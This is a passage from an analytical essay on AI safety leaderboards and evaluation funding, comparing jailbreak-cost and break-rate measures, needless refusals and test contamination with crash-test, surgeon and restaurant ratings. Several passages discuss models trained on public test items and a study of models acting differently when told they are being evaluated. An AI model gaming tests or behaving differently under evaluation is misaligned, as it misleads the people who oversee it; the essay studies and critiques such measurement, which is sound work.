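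One of the index's five components uses FORTRESS, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *FORTRESS*, by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, presents 1,010 prompts about national security and public safety, each with its own four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer. Scale Labs' FORTRESS leaderboard ranks models by the risk in their answers and shows a score for needless refusals alongside. Two scores are less convenient than one, but they let a chemistry teacher and a chatbot company weigh risk and needless refusals differently.

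Artificial Analysis took four of the five components of its safeguards leaderboard from public evaluations, and developers can train on public items. In FORTRESS, 500 of the 1,010 prompts are public. The firm is stricter about its main capabilities index, announcing in October 2026 that private test sets or held-out answers now accounted for 60% of it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Safety tests need the same protection. The fifth component of the safeguards leaderboard is the firm's own test of whether refusals hold up against common attacks. If a model did well on the public tests and badly on this one, there would be reason to suspect that it had been trained on the public items.

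The firm tests closed models through their developers' services, with whatever filters the developers have added. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety filters, since an attacker who downloaded the model would leave them out. This is a fair way to compare what an attacker would face, but it may still overstate the safety of open-weight models, because a determined attacker could also retrain them.

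The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, including help with mass-casualty weapons, hacking, self-harm and the abuse of children. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation because the right response is often a matter of judgment, and privacy because so much depends on context. This choice makes the scores easier to defend but omits some of the areas where models do worst. On Gray Swan's tests, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulative tactics).

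Industry partners told the firm which harms concerned them most. The firm developed the accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models, and with support from about two dozen other organisations. Some of these, such as AI21 and Reflection, are also developers. Consulting companies that use AI makes sense because they know which failures would hurt them. But companies that sell models benefit if the first version concentrates on the harms they already work hardest to prevent. Gray Swan is one of the supporters, so the two leaderboards launched that day aren't entirely independent.

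### Whether the leaderboards agree

OpenAI's safeguards were stronger than Google's on both FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's leaderboards, but by different margins. In July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of one for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278, a gap of at least fiftyfold. In November, Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 Neon's break rate was about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's for chemical misuse and about twice for biological misuse.

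Google may have improved its safeguards between the two models. The measures would differ even if it hadn't, because FAR.AI looks for reusable attacks and Gray Swan counts single successes. If each attempt cost ten cents, an attacker could expect to break GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards once for about $7, based on Gray Swan's rate of 1.4%. FAR.AI's limit for OpenAI's earlier model was $14,000. Both figures could be accurate, but readers would get a very different idea of the danger depending on which one a journalist quoted.

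FAR.AI's price and Gray Swan's break rate are less certain to agree with the Artificial Analysis index, because neither penalizes a model for refusing harmless requests. A chatbot that often refuses such requests could beat another on break rate but lose to it on a score that also counts those refusals, even if neither tester made a mistake.

| | FAR.AI | Gray Swan | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
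| Models | 4 at launch | 78, up to 54 on one misuse benchmark | 56 |
| Unit | Cost of finding a reusable jailbreak | Chance of a break per attempt, for misuse | Weighted average of two rates |
| Secrecy | Some attacks in reserve | Private items | Four of five components from public tests |
| Needless refusals | No effect on the price | No effect on the break rate | Lower the score |
| Possible conflict | Works for the EU regulator | Sells evaluations to developers | Model makers helped define the risks |

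*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, tried to create a common unit with a severity scale for jailbreaks. Such a scale could help a developer decide which reports to address first and help two testers describe the same jailbreak in the same terms. Developers have an interest in rating their own failures as minor, so outsiders would need to check the ratings.

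A severity grade also describes only one jailbreak, which isn't enough to compare models on a leaderboard. Two models might each have a single known jailbreak of the worst grade, but one tester might have found the first in an afternoon while a team took six months to find the second. To compare the models fairly, a leaderboard could publish how much effort it took to find a jailbreak of each grade, and how much testing was done whenever testers found nothing.

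## Public safety ratings of cars, surgeons and restaurants

AI leaderboards are new, and nobody can yet count the harm they prevent. Cars, heart surgeons and restaurants have had public ratings for decades, and researchers have compared those ratings with deaths and hospital admissions. The results range from probable success with cars to possible harm to the sickest heart patients.

### Crash tests and deaths on the road

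The US government began publishing crash-test results for new cars in the late 1970s and has rated cars from one to five stars since the 1990s. Its basic frontal test runs a car straight into a wall at 35 miles per hour. Euro NCAP, whose members include European governments and motoring clubs, has awarded up to five stars since 1997. Its rating now also covers pedestrian protection and technology that helps drivers avoid crashes.

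The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, grades cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor instead of using stars, and has studied how these grades relate to deaths. In its first frontal test, introduced in 1995, 40% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 mph. Fewer than 20% of the vehicles tested earned a good grade at first. By 2012 virtually all did, according to an IIHS report quoted in Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference*.

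*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) compared vehicles' grades in the frontal offset test with driver deaths. Vehicles with better grades tended to have lower death rates, but the pattern varied by vehicle type, and some of the differences could have been due to chance.

IIHS estimates that five of its tests have saved nearly 50,000 lives. Its researchers based this figure on the difference in death rates between vehicles with good grades and those with lower grades. That difference is evidence that the better designs protect people, but it doesn't show how many of those designs carmakers would have adopted without the ratings, for example because of new regulations or cheaper materials. The estimate is also not independent, because IIHS runs the tests.

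A grade becomes less useful once nearly every car earns the top one. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* examined measurements from a test in which a barrier hits the side of the car. For most of these measurements, at least 75% of the vehicles were within the range for a good grade, yet the measurements still predicted drivers' deaths. The driver's risk of death was 30% lower when the pillar between the front and rear doors moved 10 cm less into the cabin. Buyers who saw only the grades would have missed many of these differences, and carmakers had little reason to compete on them.

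### The side of the car that nobody tested

In 2012 IIHS introduced a harder frontal test, the small-overlap test, in which only 25% of the car's width hits the barrier. It imitates the front corner of a car striking a tree or another vehicle. Such a crash misses the main structure that absorbs the force in most frontal collisions. IIHS tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger.

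Carmakers responded quickly, and by June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles. Nearly three quarters of these then earned a good grade. Drivers seem to have benefited. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of vehicles with a good grade were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles with a poor one. The study adjusted for differences such as driver age and vehicle weight. The reduction was 11% for an acceptable grade and a statistically uncertain 5% for a marginal one, so most of the gain came from reaching an acceptable grade.

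In 2016 IIHS engineers ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had a good grade on the driver's side. Mueller and Nolan's *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (2016) reports the experiment, and IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes how each model did. In the table, "intrusion" means how far the structure pushed into the cabin.

| Model | Grade on the passenger's side | Compared with the driver's side |
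|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical structure, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Up to 10 inches more intrusion, and the pillar holding the door tore off |
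| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Up to 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

Six of the seven small SUVs did worse than "good" on the passenger's side, but only four had a much weaker structure there. The small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. Cars are also a little stronger on the driver's side because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals add bracing. Seven models are too few to show how common the problem was across the market.

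With the bumper covers off, engineers could see a difference between the driver's and passenger's sides only in the RAV4 and the Rogue. The makers of the Forester and the CX-5 had probably used thicker or stronger material on the driver's side, which nobody could have spotted without crashing the car.

IIHS was partly responsible, because it had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, and expected them to improve the passenger side later. This was a reasonable way to protect more people soon, but front-seat passengers were at risk too, and more than 1,600 of them died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

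The weak passenger sides are also the best evidence that the rating changed how makers built cars. New regulations or cheaper steel would have given a maker little reason to strengthen only one side. When IIHS ran the older test, which hits 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, both did well enough for a good grade. Many makers sell the same models in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there hit that side. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so makers knew which side would be rated.

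IIHS began grading the passenger's side in 2017 and required at least an acceptable grade for its 2018 top award. IIHS (2017) announced the first results, for 13 midsize cars: ten were good, one acceptable and two marginal. None had a marginal or poor structure. According to The Day's *Passenger side protection added to IIHS safety qualifications*, the most urgent remaining task was to improve airbags and seat belts to protect the passenger's head. The seven vehicles tested earlier were small SUVs, so comparing the two groups doesn't prove that makers had repaired weak designs. But small SUVs also improved, with five of seven earning a good grade in a later round, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*.

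Some makers were slower. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reported that the Ford Escape got a poor grade on the passenger's side, with a high risk of serious hip injury. Ford had reinforced only the driver's side for the 2017 model year, a design it had probably settled before IIHS published its 2016 results.

Consumer Reports' *15 cars earn 2018 IIHS Top Safety Pick Plus rating* credits IIHS with making its top award harder to earn every year. Crash ratings worked because a maker could raise its grade only by building a car that protected people better in the tested crash, and because IIHS added a new crash test when the old one no longer separated good cars from bad. But the ratings did not ensure that passengers were protected while makers could predict exactly where the barrier would hit.

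### Heart surgeons and the patients they turned away

A surgeon can often choose which patients to operate on, unlike a carmaker, which can't choose which crashes IIHS counts. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around a blocked artery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year.

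Both states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, so that a hospital would not look bad for taking difficult cases. But the adjustment can use only what is in the records. Two patients may both be recorded as having diabetes when the surgeon can see that one is much sicker. A surgeon who turns the sicker patient away will get a better score.

Suppose a surgeon sees 95 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying in surgery, and five very ill ones whose risk is 20%. If the records don't show this difference in risk, the surgeon's expected published death rate is 2.9% after operating on everyone and 2% after turning away the five. But if each of the five has a 40% risk of dying without the operation, turning them away raises the expected number of deaths among all 100 patients from 2.9 to 3.9.

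Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Is More Information Better?*, using records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with all other states, and separately with three neighbours: Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. They measured how ill patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before.

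They also followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Surgeons can decline bypass patients because the operation is usually planned, but hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. If bypass patients became healthier as a group and heart attack patients did not, surgeons were probably selecting healthier patients.

| Change in the previous year's hospital costs, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Three neighbouring states |
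|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |

The simplest estimate of the effect is the change in the two states minus the change elsewhere:

−7.0 − 0.1 = −7.1 percentage points.

After allowing for differences between hospitals, the team estimated that bypass patients' illness fell by about 4% to 5%. Heart attack patients showed no such fall. These results are consistent with a survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

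The report cards had some good effects. Teaching hospitals, which the team used as a stand-in for high quality, treated a larger share of the sickest heart attack patients. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and were slightly less likely to return to hospital with heart failure.

Among the sicker patients, repeat heart attacks became more common, and the rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points (the average rate for all heart attack patients was 9.4%). The evidence on deaths was mixed, with a clear increase among sicker patients in only one version of the analysis. Hospital costs in the year after a heart attack rose by about 4% compared with all other states, but by less than 2% compared with the three neighbours, and the smaller rise could have been due to chance. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients and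 society worse off, at least in the short run.

Earlier studies by Hannan and colleagues in 1994 and Peterson and colleagues in 1998 had reached the opposite conclusion, finding that deaths after bypass surgery had fallen in New York. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall, of about one percentage point, when they looked only at people who had the operation, but they attribute it to surgeons choosing healthier patients. The earlier studies could not rule this out because they had no data on the people whom surgeons turned away.

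The evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence that selection caused the harm. In the main comparison, the number of bypass operations on sicker heart attack patients hardly changed, so the harm would have to come from something else, such as delays, fewer operations to widen blocked arteries, or changes in care that the data don't record. Only two states had these report cards, so another change in their hospitals at about the same time could have affected the results. But the extra heart failure among sicker patients remained, at about 1.5 percentage points, when the team compared the two states only with their neighbours.

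The data also include at most four years of report cards. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might have stopped doing bypasses and others might have improved. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from this study and a later one by Chen and Meinecke that report cards lead to both selection and better care, but only when the public can see them. That conclusion is more favourable than the result Dranove and colleagues reported, though they did think long-run gains were possible.

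The suggested remedy was to grade hospitals on everyone who arrives with a given illness, instead of everyone who has a given operation, so that a hospital could not improve its score by declining to operate. The bypass ratings lacked this protection because the people being graded could decide which cases counted.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to introduce grade cards, and from 16 January 1998 health inspectors issued one after each inspection. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. For scores below 70, the card showed the numerical score instead of a letter. Some cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card in the window, while others at first let owners decide.

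Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) became the standard evidence that such grades work. The average inspection score rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 by the end of 1998. Much of the rise came from changes in the scoring rules, but Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points to the cards where restaurants had to display them and 3.3 points where display was optional.

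Customers responded to the cards, which gave owners a good reason to want an A. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and lowered it by 1% at those with a C.

Inspectors seem to have helped some restaurants get an A. Before 1998 the scores formed a smooth curve, but afterwards there was a sharp spike at exactly 90, the lowest score for an A. Some restaurants may have aimed for just 90, but Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short, so higher scores alone were not proof that kitchens were cleaner.

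Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors could not influence. Admissions for food-related illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County in 1998 but rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using a fuller statistical model, they estimated that compulsory display had cut these admissions by about 20%.

Since that estimate, nearly 30 places, from New York City to South Korea, have adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the estimated fall in illness in 61% of the public debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had also accepted the estimate, but began to doubt it while planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, when they found that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much from year to year that even a 20% fall would be hard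 to detect.

### Why the fall in illness is in doubt

Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995. Ho and colleagues extended the data back to 1983 and found that food-related admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994, during one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. The outbreak was mostly confined to Southern California, and its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers then introduced testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and salmonella was already falling across the region when the grade cards arrived.

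In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's model to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, it produced the same apparent benefit, although none of them had changed its grading policy.

There was also a problem with the model. Jin and Leslie wanted to know whether food-related admissions had fallen more in Los Angeles than elsewhere, after allowing for the trend in other digestive illnesses. The calculation should be

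effect = (food-related change in Los Angeles − food-related change elsewhere) − (other digestive change in Los Angeles − other digestive change elsewhere).

With the rest of Southern California as "elsewhere", and changes in log points, which are close to percentages, this gives

(−19 − (−19)) − (8 − 9) = 1, or almost nothing.

Jin and Leslie's model instead assumed that both kinds of illness had changed by the same amount outside Los Angeles. In fact one had fallen and the other had risen. Their shared trend works out at −5, and the model then gives

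(−20 − (−5)) − (9 − (−5)) = −29,

which looks like a large benefit. With the rest of California as the comparison, as in the original study, correcting this mistake cut the estimated effect of compulsory display by only about a third. The choice of comparison therefore matters more than the formula.

In their 2019 reply, also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie accept that illness did not fall significantly more in Los Angeles than in the rest of Southern California. It did fall more than in central and northern California. They suggest that the grades may also have benefited neighbouring counties, for example because restaurants there improved too. If so, those counties would be a poor comparison.

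Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, give good reasons to doubt that the benefits of grading spread from Los Angeles to the rest of the region. The region covers 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles. If the benefits had spread, illness should have fallen most in Los Angeles and later in other counties, but it fell by the same amount everywhere, starting years before grading began. Jin and Leslie's own figures add to the doubt. On an average day in the first three months of 1998, about 85% of restaurants in Los Angeles had not yet had the inspection that would give them a grade card.

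Ho and colleagues make the stronger case about the 20% figure, but they have not shown that the grades had no effect. Their estimate for compulsory display, based on data from 1993 to 2009, has a margin of error from about a 14% fall in admissions to a 23% rise, and a real fall of 10% is well within that range. They also did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand.

The grades gave owners a strong incentive, but two things could weaken the link between a better grade and better health. First, inspectors could be lenient. The Transparency Policy Project notes that Ho also found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Second, the main source of the outbreak was eggs that arrived contaminated, which restaurants could not control, although grades could influence how kitchens stored and cooked the eggs.

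## A few expensive evaluations or many cheap ones

Car safety testers could afford to run only a few kinds of crash test, and some carmakers left the untested side of the car weaker. A government that pays for AI evaluations has to make a similar choice. It can put most of its money into a few large, careful tests and risk missing the dangers they don't cover, or pay for many small ones and accept that each will be less reliable.

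### Five evaluations at $5 million each

IFP's *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025) makes the clearest proposal for concentrating the money. IFP wants the US government to set up an office called Targeted Evaluations for Long-term Objectives in Science (TELOS), perhaps inside NIST. In a 12-month pilot, a working group of government agencies, advised by outside experts, would identify five problems. TELOS, with about ten programme managers, would pay outside experts to build an evaluation for each problem and would host public leaderboards of the results.

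Each evaluation would cost $5 million and the office another $25 million, or $10 million in all per finished test. The office's share looks generous. Ten managers would cost $3.5 million at the $350,000 a year that IFP budgeted per technical employee in its estimate for CAISI, leaving more than $20 million for workshops, outside experts and other running costs.

TELOS is mainly meant to speed up science. In IFP's main example, the office would pay for a large anonymised dataset of past clinical trials, and models would predict from early data which drugs succeeded in the final phase. IFP also mentions subjects closer to safety, such as cyber defence and the risk that AI would escalate an international crisis.

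IFP expects any widely used evaluation to improve the ability it measures. Its example is FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. No model scored above 2% when the test launched in 2024, and the best scored 25% a few months later. Models might have improved just as much without the test. But if IFP is right, a prominent public leaderboard suits drug discovery and also safeguards, where everyone should want higher scores. It would be reckless to use one to measure whether models can help design a virus.

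At $5 million, a TELOS evaluation would be expensive compared with existing tests. According to IFP, TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, took 3,000 hours of labour worth nearly $1 million. UK AISI's bounty offered up to £15,000 for a typical task, so at $1.30 to the pound, $5 million would have paid for about 250 tasks. A test needs many tasks, and a set of 50 would have cost about $1.1 million with computing, so one TELOS evaluation would cost as much as four or five such sets. NIST's AITE aims for hundreds of tasks and relies on others to contribute the data, so it should pay far less for each task.

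### How many prompts it takes to tell two models apart

A larger budget can pay for more test items, which make a score more precise. Suppose model A gives harmful help on 5% of prompts and model B on 6%. If each model answers n independent prompts, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / n + 0.06 × 0.94 / n) = √(0.1039 / n).

For a measured gap of one percentage point to be significant at 95% confidence, it has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. This gives

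n = 1.96² × 0.1039 / 0.01² ≈ 4,000 prompts per model.

Even then, the tester would detect the gap only about half the time, because random error is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. For an 80% chance, the tester has to replace 1.96 with 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84), which raises n to about 8,000.

| True failure rates | Prompts per model for a 50% chance of detecting the gap | For an 80% chance |
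|---|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 5% and 7% | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| 5% and 10% | 210 | 430 |

A cheap test can therefore identify a model with very weak safeguards, but ranking closely matched models takes thousands of prompts. Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the number falls from 8,000 to about 4,000.

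The prompts also have to be independent. A contractor might write 100 scenarios and have a language model turn each into 40 variants, making 4,000 prompts. If results on variants of the same scenario have a correlation of just 0.1, those 4,000 prompts provide only about as much information as 800 independent ones. A budget of $5 million allows $625 for each of 8,000 prompts, enough for a specialist to write it and a colleague to check it. A budget of $50,000 allows about $6 per prompt, which will mostly buy variants.

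For AI agents, running a test can cost more than writing it. Pilditch (2026) notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that a single task in some agent benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of computing. At $200 an attempt, 8,000 attempts would cost $1.6 million for each model. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes how capable it appears and how hard a task it can solve, so a tester with less money may learn more from fewer, longer attempts, even if there are too few to rank similar models.

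### Why ten tests can be little better than one

The statistical argument for many tests is that their individual faults average out. One test may have a harsh judge and another may use odd scenarios. Suppose each of k tests has an error with the same variance, and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of r. The variance of their average, as a share of the variance of a single test, is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

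| Number of tests | Variance left if r = 0.2 | Variance left if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 28% | 82% |
| 100 | 21% | 80% |

The typical size of the error is the square root of the variance, so using ten tests instead of one cuts the typical error by almost half when r is 0.2 and by less than a tenth when r is 0.8. However many tests the funder adds, the remaining share of a single test's variance never falls below r. Ten tests designed by people who think differently are therefore much more useful than a hundred designed the same way.

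Tests can share errors because they are marked the same way. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Two benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by a language model, tended to rank models alike. Format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as subject did. If a government buys ten tests and has one language model mark them all, the same marking errors may affect all ten.

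Nobody can measure r directly for safety tests, because that would require knowing how safe each model really is. Researchers can only measure how similar the scores are. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on eight safety benchmarks for up to 192 models. Two of its four authors work at UK AISI. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. If the errors were as closely correlated as the scores, adding the second benchmark to the first would leave about 95% of the error variance. The correlation might instead mean that both benchmarks measure refusal well. In either case, a funder who already has one gains little by paying for the other.

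Scores on some of the benchmarks are negatively correlated. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful, had a correlation of about −0.7 with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A model that refuses more of everything scores higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but lower on OR-Bench-Hard, so an average of the three is a poor measure of whether it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

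Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three traits explained 77% of the variation between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle requests whose harm depends on context. A single trait explained only 47%. The researchers say they can't firmly choose between two traits and three, but one general "safety score" fits the data badly. Five of the eight benchmarks are labeled as tests of refusing harmful requests, but only three of those five grouped together. A funder who picked tests by their labels could easily pay for three tests of one trait and none of another.

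Benchmarks of general ability overlap even more. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though most model-benchmark pairs had no score. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models had in common. Their method used a model's scores on five benchmarks to predict its other scores, with a median error of about 4 points. Another general benchmark is therefore usually a poor use of public money. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running a predictable benchmark can still show where a model fails or whether it has already seen the test items. A score far above the prediction would be a reason to check for contamination.

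### More data doesn't fix a test of the wrong thing

Adding prompts or tests does not fix poor construct validity. Suppose a health ministry wants to know how much danger chatbots pose to hospitals, and writes 100,000 prompts asking for scam emails. It would get a very precise estimate of how often models write scam emails, but still wouldn't know how much danger they pose to hospitals. Averaging ten such tests would not reduce this fault, because a fault common to every test has r = 1 in the formula for the variance.

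Many benchmark designers don't start from a clear idea of what they want to measure. In a review by Bean and colleagues, nearly half of the benchmark articles that defined their subject used a contested definition, and "harmlessness" is one of the contested terms. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their items from easily available data. The reviewers recommend choosing items by random or stratified sampling, and say that a small, well-chosen set can be more valid than a large one and cost less to run. The extra money in an expensive evaluation should therefore go first to choosing the right tasks, then to adding more.

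Safety tests can also end up measuring general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined a dozen ordinary benchmarks into one capability score and compared it with models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores rose with capability. MT-Bench, which developers used to measure how well a model matched human preferences, correlated with the capability score at 0.79, while the ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average. A company could train a bigger model, do no safety work, and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

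Those models are now old, but the problem remains. Desai and colleagues found in 2026 that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same label. Such a test can still be useful. A model that knows more about drug interactions will give fewer dangerous answers by mistake, which should matter to a hospital. But developers will improve these scores anyway as they build better models to sell, so the tests are weak candidates for scarce safety money. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test is good.

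IFP's plan for TELOS doesn't deal with this well. Its criteria for judging the pilot are whether the office commissioned five evaluations, whether leading developers used them, and whether scores began to rise. A popular test of the wrong thing could meet all three.

Checking how a new test relates to old ones costs little by comparison. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on a powerful type of chip for their whole study. Even at $10 an hour, that would be $10,500, plus staff time and paid access to closed models. They have published their data, so a designer can run a new test on some of the same models and see whether its results resemble those of, say, a bias test or a reasoning test. A government could ask for this comparison before it pays most of a $5 million grant. The comparison can expose a test that merely duplicates an existing one, but it can't prove that a test is valid,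 because the older benchmarks may be faulty too.

### Running an expensive test cheaply

Someone who has paid for a large test doesn't have to run all of it every time. Items that almost every model passes, or almost every model fails, reveal little about how models differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a version of the item response formula in CAISI's assessments, with one extra number for each item, its discrimination a. The higher a is, the more sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If a model has a probability p of passing the item, the information the item gives about that model is

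a² × p × (1 − p).

For an item with a = 2, the information is 1 when the model has a 50% chance of passing and 0.19 when it has a 95% chance. In an adaptive test, a program gives the model one item, updates its estimate of the model's ability, and then picks the most informative remaining item.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items closely reproduced the full benchmark's ranking, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, and used 97% to 99% fewer prompts.

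Short tests can sort models roughly, but they can't separate models with similar scores. A fixed test of 25 items missed models' full scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answers, by about 5 percentage points, so it could not distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 6% one. Choosing items carefully also matters less as the test gets longer. With 50 items, a random sample estimated the full score at least as well as the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that a nearly random method did best when past results were available for only a few models, and stayed competitive when they were available for thousands. That helps governments, because a new private test has few past results.

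The savings apply only to running a test. Somebody still has to write the full set of items, and the adaptive method requires results from many models to select items from it. Short tests therefore strengthen the case for a few well-built evaluations, since an agency could pay to build one once and then run a small part of it on every new version of a model. The agency would have to keep the full set secret and change which items it uses, because a developer who knew which 25 items counted could train on those alone.

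A record of past results also helps show when a model is behaving unusually during a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should therefore act with maximum caution. One statistical check looked for odd patterns, such as failing easy items and passing hard ones, and another compared the model's score with its earlier score. Together they caught 94% to 97% of the runs with this instruction. An agency that replaces its tests every few months has no earlier score to compare with, so it could use only the first check, which alone wrongly flags about one ordinary model in ten. The experiment also didn't include models trained to escape detection.

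UK AISI has built a tool, optstop, that saves money without dropping any items in advance. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, so needless repetition is expensive. The tool continues testing only where results are still uncertain. It needs no results from other models, so it suits new tests.

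Pilditch, who works at UK AISI, tried optstop in nine settings. Eight had 2,000 planned trials (200 items, ten times each) and one had slightly fewer. The tool would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%, and by 81% on average, while changing the score by an average of 0.6 percentage points. Part of the reduction comes from planning ten repetitions of each item, and a plan with fewer repetitions would have less to cut. The settings used public benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and writing, so the reduction may differ on tests of dangerous abilities.

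The tester decides how precise the score has to be. In Pilditch's nine settings, optstop could stop once it had estimated the score to within about 2.5 points either way. A tester who wanted to separate 5% from 6% would have to set a stricter limit and would save less. A model that can carry out an attack only once in 200 attempts may still be dangerous, so when the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool treats its margin of error as five times larger and tests for longer. The 1% cut-off is a matter of judgement, and a model with a 3% success rate gets no extra testing even though a persistent attacker could well succeed with it.

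### The case for many tests

Large evaluations have to concentrate on dangers people have already thought of. Small ones could cover a wider range, but so far most haven't. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only two had designs that could reveal entirely unforeseen dangers. Funding another 200 of the usual kind would add very little breadth. The reviewers suggest more open-ended methods, such as software that continually generates new attacks, and experiments in which several AI agents interact.

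Searching for unknown dangers also requires a different calculation from estimating averages, because one sound warning is enough. Suppose one expensive test would miss a new danger 10% of the time, while each of five cheap tests would miss it half the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five cheap tests miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, which is lower than the expensive test's 10%. If the cheap tests all miss the same dangers, the chance stays at 50%. Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If each cheap test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is 23%. A broad search is therefore worth funding only if there is money left to investigate what it finds.

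Tests also become less useful over time. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 widely used language benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated, meaning the top five models' scores were too close to separate reliably. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated. At that rate, an office with five evaluations could expect about two to stop separating the best models within two years. But most of the benchmarks studied were public tests of general ability, and a private safety test might saturate faster or slower.

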